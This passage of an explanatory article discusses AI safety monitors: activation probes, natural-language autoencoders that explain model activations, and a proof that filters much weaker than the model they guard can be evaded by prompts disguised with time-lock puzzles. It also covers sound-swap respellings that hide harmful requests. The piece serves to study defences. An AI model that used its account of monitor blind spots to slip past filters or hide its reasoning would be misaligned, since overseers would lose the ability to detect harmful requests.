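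These results are for conversations about weapons, not for insults or blocked phrases on a forum. They also combine many kinds of disguise, so they don't show how a probe would handle a sound swap. In the Llama results, the vectors for badly scrambled words only partly matched those for the normal spelling, so a probe trained on normal spelling might get a weaker signal from a respelling, even when the chatbot understood enough to answer. Anthropic's probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the company's separate classifiers did.

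A probe produces only a score, so a moderator can't easily tell why it flagged a message. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. One language model describes a vector of that activity in words, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description. The pair is trained to make the rebuilt vector close to the original. If this worked well on "blushing crow", the description might mention a crushing blow or a serious setback.

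The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a readable description can be wrong. The tool also takes more compute than a probe, because the model that writes the descriptions starts out as a copy of the one it describes. The researchers used it to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before release and checked their findings with other methods.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey expects them to become more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way. If a model turns "blushing crow" into "crushing blow" without writing that step down, another program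 can't find it by reading the model's written reasoning.

### The theoretical limit on weaker filters

Most of these arrangements save money by using a checker that is much smaller than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this can't always work. Their main result assumes that:

- The filter runs much faster than the model.
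- The filter's developers can try out prompts on the model, but the filter can't inspect the model's internals while in use.
- There is a large variety of innocent prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working at once.

Under these assumptions, for some models, someone can quickly write harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones, because only the model has enough time to work out the hidden request.

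A stronger filter would avoid this result, but Ball and colleagues question whether using one makes sense. If the filter is as capable as the model, somebody has to make sure the filter is safe too, and an operator who has done that could use the filter in place of the model.

They also prove that for any model, there can be another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first one's harmless answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This applies when it is hard to tell from an answer whether it will cause harm, as with a complicated business plan, but not when a filter only checks whether an answer contains the words "crushing blow".

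The proof shows that such models can exist, but not that Claude or GPT-6 Astra is one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof behaves in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody exploited them. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed mostly theoretical until a thief used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million.

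Their result has little direct bearing on sound swaps, which take almost no computing to undo. Even the Vietnamese detector has only a few hundred swapped forms to check in a typical sentence, and an ordinary computer can check them almost instantly. Sound swaps meant for human readers also have to be simple, because people won't spend long decoding a forum post.

The hard part is deciding whether someone who wrote "blushing crow" meant "crushing blow" or an actual crow. That takes knowledge of common phrases and of the context, which a small model may lack for reasons unrelated to time-lock puzzles. A small model with that knowledge could tell the two meanings apart, and the proof does not rule out such a model.

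The proof is more relevant to messages meant only for a chatbot, which don't have to be readable by people and could take far more work to decode. It covers only filters that can't see inside the model, which gives operators a reason to consider internal monitors, but it doesn't guarantee that such a monitor would succeed.
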